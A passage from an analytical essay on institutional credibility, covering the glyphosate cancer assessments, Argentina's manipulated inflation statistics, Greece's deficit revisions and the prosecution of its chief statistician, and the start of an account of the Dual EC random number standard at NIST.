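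The difference between hazard and risk can explain why IARC and the UN residue experts reached different conclusions, since the UN experts considered only the risk from food. But EFSA and the European Chemicals Agency assessed hazard, as IARC did, so the distinction doesn't explain their disagreement with IARC. The EPA's phrase "not likely to be carcinogenic to humans" also comes from its scheme for classifying hazards.

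Differences in the products and studies explain more. Farmers spray glyphosate mixed with surfactants, which help it penetrate leaves and can be toxic themselves. IARC considered studies of these mixtures, while the EU's approval process deals mainly with glyphosate alone and leaves individual products to national authorities. In 2019, Charles Benbrook, an agricultural economist who also worked as a paid expert for people suing Monsanto, compared the tests for genetic damage that the EPA and IARC had used. The EPA had relied mostly on unpublished company tests, 99% of which found no damage, while IARC had relied mostly on published studies, 70% of which found some. Company bias could explain this gap, but so could the different products or journals' reluctance to publish tests that find no damage.

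IARC's rules favoring public evidence also kept relevant results out of its glyphosate review. Aaron Blair, who chaired the review panel, knew of unpublished results from a large study of American pesticide users that showed no link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, the cancer at the center of the dispute. He later testified that these results would have made the "probable" classification less likely.

The bodies could disagree even about what a single experiment showed. In a 1983 Monsanto study of four groups of about 50 male mice, kidney tumors appeared in 1 mouse given no glyphosate and in 0, 1 and 3 mice at increasing doses, the last of them very high. A common test for a trend across the four groups gives a 3.4% probability of a pattern at least this strong by chance, below the usual 5% cutoff, and IARC counted the result as significant. An exact version of the test, better suited to such small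 numbers, gives 6.5%, and a direct comparison of the highest-dose group with the untreated group gives 32%. Such a comparison can easily miss a real effect, because even if an untreated group of 50 had no tumors, a treated group of 50 would need five for the difference to be significant. On the other hand, researchers check dozens of tumor types, and 40 independent tests at the 5% level have an 87% chance of producing at least one false positive.

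IARC and EFSA therefore disagreed partly because they assessed different products and evidence, but more because they weighed inconsistent results differently. The Red Book recommended that agencies settle that kind of judgment in advance. The EPA had done so in its cancer guidelines, under which a significant result in either a trend test or a direct comparison is enough to reject chance as the explanation.

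The guidelines gave outsiders a way to challenge the agency. The EPA says it took its analysis to an independent scientific panel in 2016, and some members thought it had not followed its own guidelines. The agency reaffirmed its conclusion in 2017 and 2020. In June 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the human health part of the 2020 decision, partly because the agency had departed from the guidelines. The court did not find that glyphosate causes cancer, and the EPA still defended its conclusion. But the case supports the Red Book's defenders, because judges with no expertise in toxicology could compare the agency's reasoning with its own rules.

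### Undisclosed industry authorship

Published research works as an outside check only if readers know who produced it. In 2000 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro that found Roundup safe for humans. In a 2015 internal email that came out in lawsuits, a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new paper by having the company write it so that outside experts "would just edit & sign their names", and said Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. California Insider quotes the email in *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe*.

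The journal retracted the review in November 2025, 25 years after publication and about eight years after the emails became public. According to GMWatch, a campaign group, the journal's editor said that a paper by the historian Naomi Oreskes had prompted the decision. According to Nestle's (2026) summary, the retraction notice said that the authors might have received undisclosed payments from Monsanto, and that it was unclear which parts company employees had written or how much they had influenced the conclusions. These are reasons to distrust the review, but they do not show that its conclusion was wrong. In the guest editorial *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026), a large group of toxicologists called on the journal to reverse the retraction.

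The EPA says the retraction does not affect its assessment, because it uses review articles only to find individual studies and has examined more than 6,000 of those. If so, the direct damage to its findings is small, but the damage to its credibility may be larger. People who saw university scientists and a regulator reach the same conclusion would reasonably have counted them as two independent opinions. The emails make it hard to know how many of the other opinions were independent.

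### Europe opens the company files

European regulators had a similar problem. In the EU, one member state drafts the first assessment of a pesticide, and for glyphosate this was Germany. In 2019 Stefan Weber, a plagiarism specialist, and Helmut Burtscher, an environmental campaigner, reported to members of the European Parliament that half of the German text assessing published health studies had come from the manufacturers' application without attribution. The German institute replied that it was normal to adopt a company's text after checking it. But outsiders could not tell whether the institute had checked the text or only copied it.

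More than a million Europeans had already signed a 2017 petition to ban glyphosate and to base pesticide approvals only on studies commissioned by public authorities. In March 2019 an EU court ruled that EFSA had to release company studies of glyphosate that it had withheld as confidential. Later that year the EU adopted Regulation 2019/1381, which left companies to pay for their own studies but changed what they could hide. It has applied since March 2021 and has these main parts:

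- EFSA publishes the studies in an application early in the assessment, apart from details that qualify as confidential, and invites outsiders to comment and to supply other evidence.
- Companies and laboratories must register a study with EFSA before it starts, so that they cannot quietly drop one that goes badly.
- The European Commission can order additional studies to check disputed evidence and can send inspectors to laboratories.

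The rules have made EFSA's work easier to check, but there is little evidence that they have increased trust. Glyphosate is a poor test of the rules because the manufacturers applied for renewal before they took effect. In 2023 EFSA found no critical concern that would block renewal, though it noted gaps in the data. National governments twice failed to reach the majority needed for a decision, so the Commission renewed the approval on its own authority until December 2033. Those votes reflected farm and environmental politics as well as opinions of EFSA. Scientists at a Seattle symposium in March 2026 were still urging both EFSA and the EPA to act against glyphosate, according to the University of Washington's *Global scientists say regulators must address glyphosate’s strong links to health harms* (2026).

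O'Neill's complaint about paperwork that outsiders cannot use partly applies here. Toxicologists and campaign groups can reanalyze a company's rat data, but most citizens benefit only if specialists they already trust do this for them and report what they find, including when EFSA turns out to be right.

### The American dispute in 2026

By 2026 the EPA was under pressure from both sides within the same administration. In February President Trump issued an order that promoted glyphosate and declared it critical to national security (Borst, 2026, *MAHA sets target in glyphosate fight*). Kennedy, the health secretary, had once helped represent a man who sued Monsanto over his cancer. In 2025 activists from Kennedy's "Make America Healthy Again" movement drew up a petition to have Lee Zeldin, the EPA administrator, fired (Associated Press, 2026, *EPA promised a Make America Healthy Again agenda*).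 In March 2026 Zeldin told agriculture industry representatives that career scientists would decide the glyphosate review and that he had not told the scientists what it should show (Shin, 2026, *Lee Zeldin says he won’t influence EPA’s glyphosate review*).

Kennedy's department had meanwhile asked NIEHS, which it oversees, to review the evidence. In September the department and the EPA agreed to share research, with the EPA keeping sole authority over pesticide approvals (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). NIEHS scientists put three papers online in November, before peer review. They reported a positive association between glyphosate products and cancers of the blood and lymph system (Gillam, 2026, *New Research Bolsters Evidence That Glyphosate Herbicide Can Cause Cancer*).

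Both sides of the dispute cited the papers as support. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026), a press release from a conservation group, said the papers mirrored IARC's verdict and contrasted them with the "industry-influenced" EPA. Health Nerd argued that the papers basically agreed with the EPA. He pointed out that the two human studies NIEHS rated most highly found no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, and that the authors could not reasonably rule out chance.

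The NIEHS summary says that glyphosate "may be a human carcinogen" but that the effects were generally small and did not appear in every study. That conclusion is weaker than IARC's "probably" and stronger than the EPA's "not likely". It seems closest to "suggestive evidence", a middle category in the EPA's guidelines that some members of the 2016 panel had preferred.

NIEHS originally planned to formally rate the strength of the evidence. According to its *Protocol Development*, it dropped that step when it decided to publish the work as journal articles. This left readers without a verdict to compare with IARC's, but it also made it harder for the department to announce one. The hedges in the papers are probably their most credible part, because Kennedy would have welcomed a stronger result. Similarly, an EPA finding of cancer risk would be more persuasive than another finding of safety,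 because the president wants to protect glyphosate. Americans now have two federal sources on glyphosate, much as they have rival sources of vaccine advice.

The EPA expected to complete its new assessment in late 2026, but Neeley reported that it would come in early 2027. Much more now depends on the assessment. On June 25 the Supreme Court ruled 7 to 2 that people cannot sue a pesticide maker under state law for failing to warn of cancer if the EPA approved the label without such a warning (Hjelmaas, *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). In November a Missouri judge approved a settlement in which Bayer will pay cancer patients up to $7.25 billion over two decades (Lieb 2026, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer*). Bayer still denies that Roundup causes cancer, and the settlement is poor evidence either way because both sides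 had reasons to avoid a trial.

The Supreme Court's decision makes the EPA's judgment more valuable to pesticide companies, which gives them more reason to try to influence it. It also weakens an outside check, because lawsuits of the kind the court has now barred revealed Monsanto's emails about ghostwriting. Neither the journal's reviewers nor any regulator had discovered the practice.

The EPA also has less capacity to do its own science. In July 2025 it announced that it would close its Office of Research and Development, which had studied chemicals separately from the offices that write regulations. It moved some of the scientists into those offices and set up a smaller science office that answers to the administrator. The Red Book committee did not require a separate research office, and scientists who work closely with regulators may produce more useful answers. But more of the EPA's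 scientists now report to the officials whose decisions depend on their findings, and fewer colleagues elsewhere in the agency can challenge those findings.

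## Manipulated and disputed statistics in Argentina and Greece, 2004 to 2026

Argentina's government understated inflation from 2007 to 2015, even though statistical offices publish their main figures every month and anyone who buys groceries has some idea whether the inflation rate is plausible. The figures did damage even though few people believed them. Greece had the opposite problem after 2010. European auditors accepted its new deficit figures, but Greek courts convicted the statistician who had produced them.

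### How officials bent Argentina's price index

A consumer price index tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases. Statisticians survey households to find what share of their spending goes to food, rent, transport and so on, and use those shares as weights. Each month, price collectors record the prices of particular products in a sample of shops. The statistics office calculates the average price change in each category, multiplies it by the category's weight, and adds up the results. It keeps the list of shops secret because officials who had it could press those shops to hold their prices down.

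Suppose officials make two changes to a price index. They tell collectors to use frozen prices from a government list for half of all food, even where the shops don't have the goods. They also replace the health insurance plan in the index, whose price rose 30%, with one whose price rose 10%.

| Category | Share of spending | Actual price rise | Contribution to inflation | Contribution after the changes |
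|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 40% | 25% | 10.0 points | 5.0 points |
| Housing and energy | 30% | 15% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Transport and clothing | 20% | 20% | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |
| Health insurance | 10% | 30% | 3.0 points | 1.0 point |
| Total | 100% | | 21.5% | 14.5% |

Measured inflation drops by seven points, although nobody has entered a false total. Each change has a plausible excuse, since the government did announce the listed prices and statisticians do sometimes have to replace a product.

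Inflation in Argentina had reached 12.3% in 2005. According to *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia, 2016), the government pressed INDEC, the national statistics institute, during 2006 to reveal which shops it sampled, to shift weight automatically away from items whose prices rose fastest, and to use price-control lists for goods that the shops did not stock. In early 2007 the government suspended and then fired Graciela Bevacqua, the statistician in charge of the index. It replaced her with an assistant of Guillermo Moreno, the commerce secretary. Moreno had tried to obtain INDEC's confidential price data a year earlier.

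Monthly inflation fell from 1.1% in January to 0.4% in February. The switch of health plans mentioned earlier happened the same year. INDEC stopped publishing several detailed series and announced changes to its methods but never disclosed what they were. In September it altered Mendoza province's inflation rate before publishing it.

Outsiders learned of the intervention almost immediately because INDEC's employees described it publicly and demonstrated against it every month. In May 2007 a federal prosecutor reported serious irregularities. The employees faced retaliation for speaking out. INDEC cut their wages in January 2008, and government supporters assaulted some of them at the finance ministry that May.

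### Rival measures, fines and a censure

The public needed a better index, as well as the employees' word that the official one was wrong. Alberto Cavallo, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), built one from prices on large retailers' websites. Software recorded the prices of the same products every day, so the index needed neither price collectors nor the government's cooperation. He put it online in March 2008, and it showed inflation at three times the official rate. PriceStats, a company connected with his MIT project, later took over the work.

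Online prices are not a full substitute for a consumer price index, because they come mostly from big chains and leave out much of what people spend on rent and services. In a 2013 article, Cavallo applied the same method to Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. The online indexes roughly matched the official ones in those countries and diverged only in Argentina, which answered a possible objection that the method simply exaggerated inflation.

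Bevacqua helped run an inflation index that followed INDEC's old method, and nine provinces kept publishing their own figures even though the federal government pressed provinces to alter or drop them. All the unofficial measures gave similar results, on average about 10 percentage points above INDEC's. They were not completely independent, since Bevacqua's index seems to have borrowed some data from other sources in 2007, but it would be hard to explain years of agreement that way.

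In February 2011 Moreno asked private consultants to hand over their methods. Most refused, and in March the government fined some of them 500,000 pesos, about $125,000 at the time. Despite this apparent call for transparency, INDEC was keeping its own methods secret, and a consultant who named shops and products would have shown Moreno where to interfere. A judge rejected the fines in May. In September the government threatened the consultants with criminal prosecution if they kept publishing. By then opposition members of Congress, who had immunity, were publishing the average of the private estimates.

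| Inflation over the year to December | INDEC | Congress average |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9.5% | 22.8% |
| 2012 | 10.8% | 25.6% |
| 2013 | 10.9% | 28.4% |
| 2014 | 23.9% | 38.5% |

Over the first three of those years, prices rose 35% according to INDEC and nearly doubled according to the private estimates. PriceStats, which collected its own data, put annual inflation in January 2013 at 25.8%, almost the same as the Congress figure for December 2012. *The Economist* had stopped printing INDEC's figure in 2012 and used the PriceStats index instead.

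The International Monetary Fund (IMF) moved more slowly. In 2010 it agreed to help Argentina repair its statistics. Members must supply the IMF with accurate economic data, and in July 2011 it found that Argentina had breached this obligation for both inflation and GDP. It issued a formal statement of concern in September 2012 and a declaration of censure on February 1, 2013 (IMF, 2016). The IMF had never censured a member over its data before.

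The censure led Argentina to replace the index in January 2014, but the government that had wanted low figures still controlled the new one. The new index roughly matched private estimates for a few months, then diverged from them again. In April 2014 the government announced that it would stop publishing the official poverty rate.

### How households read the biased figures

In December 2012, Cavallo and his co-authors tested whether ordinary Argentines believed INDEC's inflation figures, ignored them, or tried to infer the truth from them. They used an established online opinion survey of 3,138 adults. A group of 750 received no information. Six other groups of about 400 each read one sentence stating that annual inflation was approximately 10%, 20% or 30%, according to either an official INDEC indicator or an unofficial one. Everyone then estimated inflation over the past year and predicted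 it for the next.

All six messages had a real source. INDEC's consumer price index had risen about 10%, but its measure of prices across the whole economy had risen about 20% and its wage index about 30%. The government couldn't lower all of its statistics together. If it had reported a 10% rise in economy-wide prices, the official growth rate would have exceeded 15%, which nobody would have believed.

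The table gives each group's average estimate of inflation over the past year. Respondents who received no information put it at 28.3%.

| Inflation rate in the message | Official source | Unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.6% | 26.4% |
| 20% | 33.6% | 28.9% |
| 30% | 42.1% | 34.8% |

People apparently added about ten points to whatever inflation rate INDEC reported, which was roughly the true size of its bias. An official 10% had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 20% (a difference of 0.3 points), and an official 20% had nearly the same effect as an unofficial 30% (a difference of 1.2 points). Neither difference was statistically significant. If people had ignored INDEC, all its figures would have had about the same effect, and if they had taken its figures at face value, each would have had the same effect as an equal unofficial figure.

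Cavallo and colleagues had predicted this with a model in which a person combines three things:

estimate = (1 − *v* − *w*) × prior belief + *v* × unofficial rate + *w* × (official rate − perceived bias)

The weights *v* and *w* depend on how precise the person thinks each source is. Someone who believes that INDEC's figure is ten points too low uses a bias of −10 and converts a reported 10% into 20% before weighting it. The official figure should also get less weight than an equally precise unofficial one, because the person can't be sure of the size of the bias.

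The result has limits. About 61% of the respondents had finished college or other higher education, compared with 16% of Argentine adults, and only 24% had voted for the president, Cristina Kirchner, who had won 54% of the vote in 2011. Reweighting the sample to look more like the population gave similar average results. People also tend to move their answers towards any number an interviewer has just mentioned, and the researchers' earlier work suggested that only about half of the reaction in such surveys is real learning. In comments published alongside the study, the economist Stefan Nagel pointed out that respondents probably assumed every official figure was the consumer price index, which made the messages misleading even though each was true. Another economist, Ricardo Reis, noted that the data could not show how people corrected the official figures. For example, a person who doubled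 every official figure would also have treated an official 10% like an unofficial 20%.

After nearly six years of manipulation, reading the official inflation rate made no measurable difference to people's estimates of inflation. Those who read that official inflation was 10%, the rate INDEC was publishing for consumer prices, estimated inflation at 28.6%, compared with 28.3% among those who read nothing. This is the comparison that matters most to a government, and it doesn't depend on the exact form of the correction.

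### What the manipulation cost

Some of the harm fell on people with contracts tied to the official index, and little of it came from Argentines underestimating inflation. Argentina had about $50 billion of debt whose payments rose with official inflation. An investor who held such a bond from the end of 2010 to the end of 2013 received 35% more pesos while prices rose 98%, a loss of about a third in real value. The government's own pension funds came to hold most of these bonds, so much of what the treasury saved was money it owed to another part of the state. New lenders protected themselves, and in 2008 the government had to pay Venezuela 15% interest on new debt.

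The manipulation also made inflation more uncertain. People who corrected the official rate could correct it by different amounts, and nobody could be sure that the bias would stay the same from month to month. Nagel cited a study by Drenik and Perez that found 13% more variation in prices after the manipulation began, as one would expect if shops could no longer agree on the general rate of inflation.

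The government also found it harder to persuade people when inflation really fell. In early 2013 it froze the prices of hundreds of supermarket products, and annual inflation on the PriceStats measure dropped from 25.8% in January to 17.7% in May. Households still expected inflation of close to 30%. They may have reasoned, correctly, that the freeze would not last. But people in the experiment also responded less to low figures. Raising the figure in the message from 20% to 30% moved their estimates about twice as much as raising it from 10% to 20%, even when the source was unofficial. Cavallo and colleagues suspect that years of understatement had taught Argentines to discount any low number. They could not test this directly, because nobody had run the same experiment before the manipulation began.

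Households could correct the official rate because inflation was high enough for everyone to pay attention, newspapers printed private estimates to compare it with, and the bias stayed fairly stable. In Ecuador, by contrast, a software bug distorted the official inflation rate for several months, and Nagel cites evidence that people's expectations followed the error. A statistic with a constant bias is also still partly useful, because it rises and falls with the true value. The captured safety evaluator in the earlier example passes every product, so its audience has nothing to correct.

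People can also correct for a bias that doesn't exist. In an American survey by the same researchers, 32% of respondents did not trust official inflation figures. They expected inflation of 6.4% on average, compared with 4.2% among everyone else. Other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. But if the distrustful respondents raised their estimates to correct for manipulation that wasn't happening, they ended up worse informed.

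### Rebuilding the index, 2015 to 2016

Mauricio Macri, an opponent of the Kirchners, became president in December 2015. He put Jorge Todesca, an economist whose consultancy Moreno had fined, in charge of INDEC, and Bevacqua returned as technical director. Both had a record of publishing figures that the previous government objected to, which gave the public better evidence of their independence than a promise could have.

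Todesca compared the institute to "scorched earth" and suspended the price index. Argentina, which had one of the world's highest inflation rates, went about half a year without a national measure of inflation, and INDEC referred people to the indexes of Buenos Aires city and San Luis province. Bevacqua said in January that a new index would take eight months. In February Macri's government fired her, as an earlier government had. INDEC published the new index in June 2016 and warned users to treat everything it had released between January 2007 and December 2015 with reservation.

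The first monthly rate from the new index was 4.2%, a very unwelcome figure. Its publication was weaker evidence of independence than it looks, because the government was six months into its term and could still blame its predecessor.

In August the IMF (2016) praised INDEC's openness but kept the censure. Its board wanted to see how the index performed in practice, and sent staff to work with INDEC on the remaining methodological problems. On November 9, 2016, the board concluded that the index met international standards and lifted the censure. This time the IMF had a published method, several months of results and its own staff's inspection to judge by, whereas in 2014 Argentina had offered little more than a new index.

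The repair seems to have lasted. In early 2026 official inflation was still generally in line with independent economists' forecasts, according to Miller's Reuters report, *In Argentina, inflation data row kindles fears of political meddling*. That agreement is good evidence that the figures were trustworthy, but the events of that February showed that how far the public trusted them was a separate question.

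### A postponed update and an unwelcome fall in 2026

The rebuilt index still used weights from a 2004 household spending survey. INDEC had announced that it would switch to more recent weights with the January 2026 data, but President Javier Milei's government postponed the change. INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned in early February. Economy minister Luis Caputo acknowledged a disagreement with Lavagna over the delay and said on the radio that he and Milei did not want the new method until inflation had come down for good.

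Old weights matter because people's spending changes. Argentines now spend a larger share of their money on housing and utilities than in 2004, and Milei had cut subsidies for gas and electricity. If 5% of the basket moves from goods whose prices rise 25% a year to services whose prices rise 45%, annual inflation goes up by one percentage point. Five market sources told Reuters that the new formula would probably have shown inflation at least slightly higher. Even a small difference mattered politically, because lower inflation was Milei's main achievement and he had promised a monthly rate below 1% by August.

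Julia Strada, an opposition congresswoman, called the delay "a trick", but it differed from what Moreno's people did. In 2007 INDEC hid its methods and published numbers that its own staff knew were wrong. In 2026 it kept applying a known method to honestly collected prices. Anyone could estimate what other weights would have produced and judge how far off the index was likely to be, which users of the falsified index could not do.

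However, the delay fits the definition of interference that Aragão and Linsi adopted. The government stood to gain, and it overrode the judgment of the agency's head on a technical matter. Caputo's reason made the delay worse, because it tied the date of the change to how the results would look. Countries normally set such a timetable in advance so that nobody can choose a convenient month.

The effect on credibility was out of proportion to the effect on the figures. An insurance worker told Reuters that her trust in the agency had fallen to "zero", and an analyst was surprised at how openly the government admitted its motive. These are only two voices, and some of Milei's supporters shrugged the matter off. But Argentines had seen a government remove a statistician over the price index before, and it was reasonable for them to fear the worst. (Lavagna resigned, unlike the US labor statistics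 commissioner whom President Trump fired in 2025.)

In September the dispute moved to data on economic activity. INDEC reported that activity had fallen 2.9% in July, after a 0.6% fall in GDP in the second quarter, and JPMorgan forecast another contraction in the third (Reinhold, 2026, *Por qué Milei cuestiona los datos de actividad*). Milei denied that Argentina was in recession. He said that the seasonally adjusted data "measure badly" when an economy is changing its structure, and accused economists of intellectual dishonesty (ANDigital, 2026, *Milei negó recesión*). Camarano, in *Del festejo al cuestionamiento del INDEC*, pointed out that Milei had earlier cited INDEC's figures as proof of his success.

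Milei's technical argument had some merit. Seasonal adjustment removes changes that recur every year. If output usually drops 5% in January because of the summer holidays, statisticians treat a 5% drop in January as no change. They estimate the pattern from past years, so the adjustment is wrong for a while when the pattern shifts. Milei preferred another INDEC series, the trend-cycle, which smooths out monthly swings. His government read it as showing slower growth instead of a decline.

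But statisticians normally calculate the trend-cycle by smoothing the seasonally adjusted series, so it inherits errors in the seasonal pattern, though averaging over several months cancels some of them. Smoothing also works best with data from before and after a given month, and for the latest months the later data don't exist yet. The trend-cycle is therefore least reliable when people want to know whether a recession has just begun. In *¿Los datos oficiales no reflejan la realidad económica?* (Fernández Nadale, 2026), economists said that the official data needed careful reading, but that the government's favorite series also had limits and it was better to use several indicators.

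The government then defended INDEC's method, or at least left it unchanged. La Nueva's *El Gobierno relativizó la volatilidad de los indicadores y no prevé cambios* (2026) reported that, according to people close to Milei, he had been describing volatility, not criticizing how INDEC worked. His spokesman, Adrián Ravier, conceded that some methods needed updating but ruled that out for now because a change with an election approaching would invite criticism, according to ANR's *Tras las críticas de Milei al INDEC, el Gobierno descartó cambios* (2026).

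Leaving the method alone had preserved a flattering inflation rate in February, but in September it kept an embarrassing activity figure on INDEC's website. The September decision is evidence in the government's favor, since Moreno would hardly have let such a figure stand. Milei's remarks may still have reduced INDEC's credibility somewhat.

### Greece's deficit figures

Argentina's government wanted low inflation figures mainly for an audience at home, while the Greek governments of the 2000s wanted low deficit figures for the European Union, whose rules limit a government's annual deficit to 3% of GDP. Each member country reports its own figures twice a year to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat can question the figures, visit the country, publish the figures with a formal reservation, or amend them.

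A government's deficit is the gap between what it spends and what it takes in. To measure it, statisticians have to decide whether a loss-making state railway is part of the government, and whether a fighter jet counts as spending when the air force receives it or when the treasury pays. Greece's reported deficit rose or fell with such decisions, and sometimes because officials had reported wrong numbers.

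| Deficit for the year | Earlier figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 1.8% of GDP | 3.4% (2004) |
| 2003 | 1.7% | 4.6% (2004) |
| 2009 | 3.7% (forecast, spring 2009) | 12.5% (October 2009), 13.6% (April 2010), 15.4% (November 2010) |

The 2004 revisions followed a change of government and a review with Eurostat. They corrected the treatment of military spending, interest and the surpluses of social security funds, among other things, and showed that Greece had exceeded the 3% limit in 1999, the year on which its entry into the euro depended. They also benefited the new government, which could blame the old one. But Eurostat had accepted the earlier figures and had few powers to check the data that national offices sent it.

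The same thing happened on a larger scale after the election of October 2009. The new government more than tripled the deficit forecast, and investors began to doubt that Greece could pay its debts. In January 2010 the European Commission reported severe irregularities in the Greek data and said that weak institutions had exposed the data to political pressure. Later that year the EU gave Eurostat powers closer to an auditor's, including access to the accounts of individual government bodies. Greece replaced its statistical service with an independent authority, ELSTAT.

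Andreas Georgiou, a Greek economist with a long career at the IMF, became president of ELSTAT, Greece's statistical agency, in August 2010. In November he sent Eurostat revised figures for 2006 to 2009, which included several loss-making public companies as part of the government and debt that earlier governments had hidden in currency swaps. Eurostat had expressed a reservation about the Greek data that spring, but it published the revised figures without one and continued to publish Greek data without reservations.

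The growth of Greece's debt provided a rough check on the deficit figure that didn't depend on Eurostat. A government that spends more than it takes in has to borrow the difference, and its lenders keep their own records of what it owes. Greece's debt grew by roughly 16% of GDP during 2009, about what one would expect from a deficit of 15.4%.

### The prosecution of Andreas Georgiou

Georgiou's critics in Greece, including a member of ELSTAT's board, accused him of inflating the deficit. In 2013 prosecutors brought charges that could have led to life imprisonment. Courts examined the accusation for years and had permanently dropped it by 2019.

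An Athens appeals court did convict ELSTAT's former director on a procedural charge. On August 1, 2017, it gave him a two-year suspended sentence for failing in his duty, because he had not told the agency's board before he sent the 2010 figures to Eurostat, according to Agence Europe's *Former director of Greek statistical institute gets two-year suspended sentence*. His lawyer, in a report by Courthouse News, compared this to charging a driver over a fatal crash and then convicting him of not renewing his license.

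The prosecution complained that Georgiou had not put the deficit to a vote. But the European code of practice gives the head of a statistical office "sole responsibility" for deciding on methods and publication. *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues*, by the economist Xafa, makes this argument in his defense. The court's view wasn't absurd, since a board that sees the figures first might stop a rogue director, but board members chosen by politicians could also use a vote to block any number their patrons disliked.

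Georgiou also faced criminal and civil cases for "simple slander" after he defended the new figures against the old ones. Under Greek law, even true statements could count as simple slander if they damaged someone's reputation. A court gave him a suspended one-year sentence in 2016, which the supreme court later annulled. In the civil case, a court ordered him in 2017 to pay damages and publish much of the judgment as a public apology, according to the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021).

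The legal position of Andreas Georgiou, the former head of Greece's statistics agency, began to improve in 2023. In March the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that Greece had denied him a fair trial on the breach-of-duty charge. In May the Greek supreme court annulled the ruling against him in the civil slander case, and in July the government withdrew its challenge to the European judgment, Amstat News (2023) reported. The supreme court later agreed to reopen the breach-of-duty case and scheduled a hearing for September 2025, according to an announcement by ISI (2025), the international association of statisticians.

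Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported on September 14, 2026 that the supreme court had annulled his conviction, presumably in the reopened case. That evening, bankingnews.gr's *Δικαιώθηκε μετά από 15 χρόνια ο άνθρωπος που «έσπασε» το απόστημα* (2026) called the decision an acquittal. Its wording was nearly the same as the Italian newspaper's, so the two reports should probably count as one source.

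The ruling clears Georgiou, but it came sixteen years after he sent the figures. During that time, any Greek statistician with an unwelcome number could have seen what happened to him.

### Why the audit convinced foreigners and not Greeks

Eurostat's approval made ELSTAT's data credible outside Greece. On the day of Georgiou's 2017 conviction, the European Commission declined to comment on the ruling but said it had "full confidence" in ELSTAT's data from 2010 onwards, Courthouse News reported. Successive Greek governments used the same data in their budgets and reports. Xafa (2025), in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou*, stressed the contradiction that Greek governments accepted Georgiou's figures while Greek prosecutors pursued him for producing them.

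Part of the explanation is that an audit reassures people only as far as they trust the auditor. For example, a foreign investor and a Greek opponent of the bailout might each see a 50% chance that ELSTAT inflated the deficit. Both know that an honest auditor would reject inflated figures nine times out of ten and would always accept sound ones. The investor sees a 5% chance that the auditor would knowingly approve inflated figures, so the auditor's approval lowers the investor's suspicion of ELSTAT from 50% to 13%. The opponent puts that chance at 80%, so the same approval lowers the opponent's suspicion only to 45%.

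Many Greeks had reason to start out like the second observer. Eurostat belongs to the European Commission, which was setting the terms of Greece's loans with the IMF and the European Central Bank, and Georgiou himself had come from the IMF. To critics, the people who were supposed to settle the dispute looked like parties to it. The theory that they had conspired to exaggerate the deficit was still weak, because a larger deficit meant that the lenders had to find more money and that Eurostat had to admit how badly it had been fooled.

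The figures also came during a crisis in which the economy eventually shrank by about a quarter and lenders demanded cuts to wages and pensions. As Brockner and Bianchi's work on distrusted authorities would predict, a fair process was not enough to win over people who were losing so much. The accusation was also useful to politicians. Members of the government that had left office in 2009 could use it to say that the record deficit was not theirs, and opponents of the bailouts could use it to say that the whole program rested on a lie.

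Argentines could compare the official inflation rate with what they paid in shops and with estimates from consultants, provinces and opposition politicians. Greek households could not tell from daily life whether the deficit was 12% or 15% of GDP. Greece also had no domestic body outside the government that skeptics trusted to recalculate the deficit from the original accounts. If economists at a Greek university or in an opposition party had done so and reached the same answer, Georgiou's accusers would have found it harder to dismiss the figure as a foreign plot.

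It is uncertain how many Greeks shared the accusers' view. The prosecutions are evidence about judges, prosecutors and politicians rather than the public, and a determined minority can keep a case going for a long time.

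## How the Dual EC random number standard discredited NIST, 2004 to 2014

Unlike Greece, which had no outside expert whom skeptics trusted to recalculate its deficit, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had capable outsiders checking its work but mostly ignored them. In 2006 NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that publishes encryption standards, approved Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers. In 2007 cryptographers announced that the method could let its designer read other people's encrypted messages, but NIST kept it in the standard. NIST changed course in 2013, after documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had planted the weakness.

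### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser connects to a bank's computer, the two agree on a secret key and use it to scramble what they send. A typical key is one of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible numbers, too many for an eavesdropper to try. But an eavesdropper who can predict the numbers the bank's computer generates can work out the key, however good the cipher is.

Computers collect a little true randomness from physical sources and stretch it with a *pseudorandom number generator*. The generator keeps a secret number called its *state*. At each step it calculates a new state from the old one, and an output from the new state. The algorithm is public, so anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output. Some outputs are also public, such as the random numbers that the two sides of a secure web connection send each other at the start, which anyone on the network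 can read. A safe generator must therefore make it infeasible to calculate the state from an output.

Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain in *Dual EC* that most software developers cannot judge whether a random number generator is safe, and they rely on standards bodies to choose safe ones. NIST therefore acts as a measurement institution when it approves a generator.

### The legal duty to consult the NSA

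The Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 makes NIST responsible for security standards for federal computer systems outside national security. Companies and foreign users have adopted many of these standards voluntarily. According to NIST, the law also requires it to consult other agencies, including the NSA, to avoid conflicting government standards.

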